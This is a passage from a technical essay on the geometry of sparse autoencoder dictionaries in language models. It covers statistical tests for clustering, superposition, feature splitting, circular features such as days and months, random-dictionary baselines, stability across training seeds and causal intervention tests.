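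| The clusters match meaning or co-activation | Labels or firing patterns collected without using the geometry, and a permutation test |
| The model uses the clusters | Interventions that change its output as predicted, with controls |

Rejecting uniformity supports only the claim in the top row. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose a dictionary in the running example has an effective dimension of 1,200. The Bingham test would almost certainly reject uniformity whether the dictionary had clusters or was one smooth, elongated cloud, so an analyst who thought clusters had a 50% chance before the test should still think so after the rejection.

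Some claims lower down can hold without those above them. For example, Li and colleagues' co-occurrence result links geometry to co-activation without showing that separate clusters exist. A model could also rely heavily on a group of features whose directions are perpendicular to each other.

### What a non-rejection leaves open

A non-rejection rules out far more for a full dictionary than for a few hundred labelled latents. If the two-sided Bingham test does not reject on a full dictionary, the observed mean squared cosine is within about 0.02% of its null value. With 100 equal clusters, this would limit the cosine within clusters to about 0.003, unless repulsion elsewhere in the dictionary cancelled the effect. If the packing test does not reject either, there are no tight pairs.

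A dictionary that passes every test may still contain groups of related latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that latents that jointly represent one concept may be nearly perpendicular. Such a group is visible in the latents' firing patterns but not in their directions.

The model's own features could also cluster while the dictionary looks uniform, either because the SAE found only a small share of them or because the dictionary vectors stayed near their random starting points.

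### What superposition predicts

Superposition requires only that most feature directions be nearly perpendicular. Random placement would meet this requirement, so if nothing else affected the directions, the uniform null would be roughly right.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in small networks that features with equal importance and frequency formed regular polytopes, such as opposed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, because these shapes keep interference low. Each shape had its own small subspace, perpendicular to the others. This result is still the best-known geometric prediction of superposition, but it came from artificial data in which the features were mostly independent.

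Suppose that a dictionary's directions form regular pentagons, each in its own plane. The directions are equally spread along every axis, so the standardised Bingham statistic in 2,304 dimensions is about −1,150, its lowest possible value. But neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, far above the packing test's cutoff of 0.128. The packing test would therefore reject in the direction that usually suggests clustering, even though the features formed pentagons because that arrangement reduces interference.

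### Is feature geometry outside the superposition hypothesis?

Jake Mendel argued in 2024, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that the positions of features carry important information that superposition leaves out. Suppose we had a perfect list of a model's features, with a description of each and of when it is active, and built a copy of the activation space by assigning the features any nearly perpendicular directions. According to Mendel, the copy would be much less useful to the model than the original. The evidence is that the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, that UMAP plots of features show rich structure, and that large dictionaries place similar features close together. In a later review of the post, Scherlis argued that the cosines between features have meaning, which they should not if features overlap only because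 space is short.

The UMAP plots are the weakest part of this argument, since they can make noise look clustered. The order of the days is much harder to explain as an artefact. Mendel also suspects that researchers found the circles because they are two-dimensional and easy to see, so other structure may be going unnoticed.

The post mentions one way to rescue the superposition account, which is to add the correlations between features to the description. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how much this can explain. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, and trained a small network to compress this list into m numbers and rebuild it. If $f_j$ is 1 when word j is present and $w_j$ is its direction, the network's estimate for word i is

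$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values by zero and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The sum is the interference. When words occur independently, it is noise, and the network does best to keep the cosines small. When two words often occur together, a positive cosine between them helps, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. In passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the network's estimate for "Beatles" 81% of the time.

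With m = 200, the word directions formed groups by meaning, such as sports and proper names. The groups faded as m rose to 800 and returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours shared directions because projecting all the words onto m shared dimensions requires a total squared weight of only m, while keeping the words separate requires about one per word. The months formed a circle, as they do in a principal component analysis of the raw word counts, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages.

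So superposition predicts clusters of correlated features when a network has few dimensions for the number of features it represents, and finding clusters is not evidence against it. However, the network in the experiment is far simpler than a language model, and the evidence for groups of related words is a set of UMAP plots coloured by category, without a null model.

Correlations do not explain every shape either. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The cities still formed a map, because the network had learned to represent their two coordinates, which the task required. *Spectral Superposition (2026)* also treats geometry as part of how features interact rather than as a by-product. Mendel's argument therefore still applies to features whose arrangement reflects a quantity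 the model uses in its computation, but much less to clusters of related topics.

### Feature splitting

The simplest explanation of a cluster in a dictionary is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one broad feature among several latents for special cases. These latents have similar decoder directions because they write similar things to the residual stream. A cluster of twenty latents may therefore correspond to only one direction in the model.

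An analyst can check whether splitting caused the cluster by training a narrower dictionary on the same activations. If it did, one or two latents near the cluster's centre should replace its members. Not every latent splits in a larger dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of several sizes and found that 59% of the latents in a dictionary of 512 had a match in all the larger ones. The share was 73% for a dictionary of 4,096 and 48% for one of 32,768.

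### One feature covered by several latents

A cluster can also come from a single feature that needs more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. If a feature's values lie on a circle, a few latents could cover the circle's plane, but nearly every value would then need two active latents. Because training penalises active latents, the SAE tends to learn many latents instead, each pointing at one part of the circle, so that one is usually enough.

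The number of latents can be large. If only one may be active at a time, keeping the error below 10% of the circle's radius takes 32 latents, and neighbours then have a cosine of 0.98. If two may be active, three latents represent every point exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. For a feature of dimension D and at most k active latents, with k < D, the number of latents needed for a relative error of ε grows at least in proportion to

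$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{(D-k)/k}.$$

The paper also proves that extra latents lower the training loss even when there are already enough, but only for SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths. Gemma Scope penalises the number of non-zero strengths, so this result does not cover the running example.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping decoder directions with high cosines and plotting what each group contributed to the activations. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They also scored all 1,000 groups on how hard their contributions were to break down into simpler features. The days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They do not know why they found so few such features. According to a comment on Mendel's post, most of the clusters did not seem obviously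 interesting.

The ratios of latents to dimensions reported earlier, a median of 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2, are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem, because ordinary feature splitting could produce about the same medians. Even 20 perpendicular directions need only 16 dimensions to capture 80% of their variance, a ratio of 1.25. If variance is measured from the origin, a round cluster of 20 directions needs 12 dimensions when the pairwise cosines are 0.5, a ratio of 1.67, and nine when they are 0.65, a ratio of 2.22.

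The shape of a group after subtracting its centre is more informative. If seven latents for the days of the week form a ring, two dimensions contain all the remaining variance, while in a round cluster of seven the best two contain only about a third. If half of each vector's squared length lies along a shared axis and the other half forms the ring, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.81 and the most distant ones 0.05. In a round cluster, all the cosines would be similar.

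### When cosines miss the group

Clustering by cosine finds some multi-dimensional features and misses others. Bhalla and colleagues studied this using artificial data with known answers. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions, added a few of them together to make each data point, and trained SAEs with 512 latents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of this work by the interpretability company where much of it took place, describes three outcomes:

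- Shattering: each latent covers its own small part of the shape.
- Compact capture: a few latents act as coordinates for the whole shape.
- Dilution: a moderate number of latents cover overlapping parts, which is what SAEs do on real language models.

The outcome depended on how many latents could be active at once. Compact capture was best at about four and worse with fewer or more. The same features can therefore give a clustered or unclustered dictionary depending on a training setting, which is a good reason to compare several sparsity settings before attributing clusters to the model.

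Bhalla and colleagues then took nine latents from an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperatures, and compared ways of sorting them into those groups. Decoder cosines failed, but two measures based on firing patterns worked. The better motivated one estimates how strongly two latents affect each other's firing after accounting for all the others. Latents that cover different parts of one shape rarely fire together, so a strong negative link can also indicate a shared feature. The sample is very small, and Engels and colleagues did find the days by their cosines in other models. Still, an analyst who wants to know which latents belong together should look at their firing patterns as well as their directions.

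### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | When members fire | In a wider dictionary | With another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | On different special cases | More members | Similar centre, perhaps different members |
| One multi-dimensional feature | On neighbouring values | More members in the same subspace | Same subspace, perhaps different members |
| Correlated features | Often in the same texts | Largely the same features | Largely the same members |
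| Dictionary artefacts | Almost never, or on outlier tokens | Hard to predict | Few or no counterparts |

These are rough expectations, and one cluster may have several causes. Of these explanations, only correlated features imply that the model itself has many separate directions close together. Splitting and multi-dimensional features also reflect something real in the activations, but in those cases the number of directions in the cluster depends on the SAE.

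As a further caution, Mendel describes a hypothetical space in which the distance between two sentences reflects their difference in meaning. A sentence about a blue boat would be close to sentences about boats and to sentences about blue things. The points would form clusters because the world contains many similar sentences, not because the space is built out of clusters. An SAE trained on this space might find latents for "blue" and "boat" and describe the space fairly well without capturing the principle that distance reflects difference in meaning.

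### Trained dictionaries against random ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published at ICML in 2026, questions whether SAEs find a model's features. Its first experiment used artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 true feature directions. The researchers drew 3,200 of these directions uniformly from the sphere in 100 dimensions and made some features much more common than others. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each token, recovered 43%.

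The true directions here satisfied the uniform null exactly. Most vectors in the learned dictionaries were not true features, so testing them would have revealed little about how the true features were arranged. Features in real models are correlated, which may make them even harder to recover.

The second experiment compared ordinary SAEs on real models with SAEs that had random parts. One baseline froze the decoder vectors at random values and trained only the rest. Another let them move, but kept each within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. A third froze the encoder instead. The scores were close:

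| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline scores come from two different baselines, 0.69 from one with a frozen decoder and 0.73 from one whose decoder could change slightly. Both were close to the trained SAEs but not equal to them. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

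The frozen decoder's directions are drawn uniformly, so they satisfy the uniform null by construction. Yet the decoder still scored 0.67 on predicting concepts at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary that looks uniform can therefore have useful latents, so useful latents are not evidence that a dictionary has structure.

The reconstruction scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that the placement of directions matters. At the same layer, uniform frozen directions explained 43% of the variance, frozen directions drawn with the covariance of the activations explained 57%, and trained directions explained 85%. Matching the covariance thus closed about a third of the gap between uniform and trained directions. The paper reports no test of clustering, and its results do not show that the geometry of trained dictionaries is random or unimportant.

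The limit of 0.8 also allows more clustering than it seems to. If 20 perpendicular vectors all moved as far towards their common centre as the limit permits, their pairwise cosines would be 0.56. A dictionary that stays near its random start can therefore still contain tight clusters, so the baseline's good scores do not show that it had none.

### Agreement between training runs

If a cluster reflects the model, it should reappear when the SAE is retrained from another seed. The evidence so far is mostly about single latents, and the results vary with the dictionary's size and training method. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that 92% of latents had a match in a second run for dictionaries of 512 latents, 87% for 4,096 and only 54% for 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than an older type that penalises the sum of the strengths, even at the same sparsity. *Aligned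 Training* (2026) improved agreement between dictionaries by tying each latent's encoder vector to its decoder vector. Disagreement between runs therefore comes partly from the training method.

Any measure of agreement between dictionaries should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, estimates this by taking two random dictionaries of the same size as the real ones and matching them by the same method. In the running example, a random direction's best match in another random dictionary has a cosine of about 0.08, so chance cannot explain matches above the usual threshold of 0.7.

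That threshold is less suitable for clusters. Suppose two runs each produce 20 latents around the same centre, with pairwise cosines of 0.7 but otherwise unrelated members. Each latent from one run then has a best match of about 0.71 in the other, so all 20 count as stable although none of them recurs. If the pairwise cosines are 0.5, the best match is about 0.52 and all 20 count as unstable, although the cluster itself recurs. Comparing the average directions of the two clusters solves the problem, giving a cosine of 0.95 even when the pairwise cosines are 0.5.

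Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this pattern in GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions did almost as well on another run, further evidence that these latents occupy much the same subspace each time. The unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents to make up for how rarely they fire.

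Bhalla and colleagues offer the explanation that straight directions can cover a curved shape in many equally good ways, and each run finds a different one. If so, a group of latents could be unstable even when the feature is perfectly stable. For a claim about clusters, an analyst should therefore check whether the centre or the subspace recurs across runs, and compare that agreement with the agreement between covariance-matched random dictionaries.

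### Causal tests

Recurring clusters could still be structure that the model inherits from its training text and never uses. Testing whether the model uses them requires changing the activations and observing the output.

The best evidence comes from questions about the calendar. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point elsewhere in the plane, the answer depended on its angle. This shows that the model uses the circular arrangement itself, which is a stronger result than showing that the plane matters.

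At layer 8, a plane found by clustering decoder directions worked nearly as well for this purpose as one fitted to the activations. The new answer's average lead in the model's output scores was 2.01 with the plane from clustering and 2.58 with the fitted one. At layer 6, the plane from clustering still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted one had no useful effect.

GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. A clear geometric pattern in a model does not mean the model can use it for the task the pattern suggests.

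Random baselines did as well as trained SAEs on causal editing, so a successful edit without controls is weak evidence for any particular latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* used controls to test a type of SAE that learns small subspaces instead of single directions. When it removed the subspace for months from Mistral 7B's activations, the probability that the model named a month where one was expected fell from 86% to 41%. Removing other subspaces, including one that also responded to months, left the probability at 85% or 86%.

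None of these experiments covers large regions such as the one for mathematics and code. An analyst could remove the main dimensions of such a region and check whether this worsens predictions on mathematical text more than removing the same number of other dimensions with the same variance. Even a clear result would show only that the model uses the features in the region. Showing that the model benefits from having them close together would require moving them apart, adjusting the later layers to read the new directions, and finding that the model got worse.
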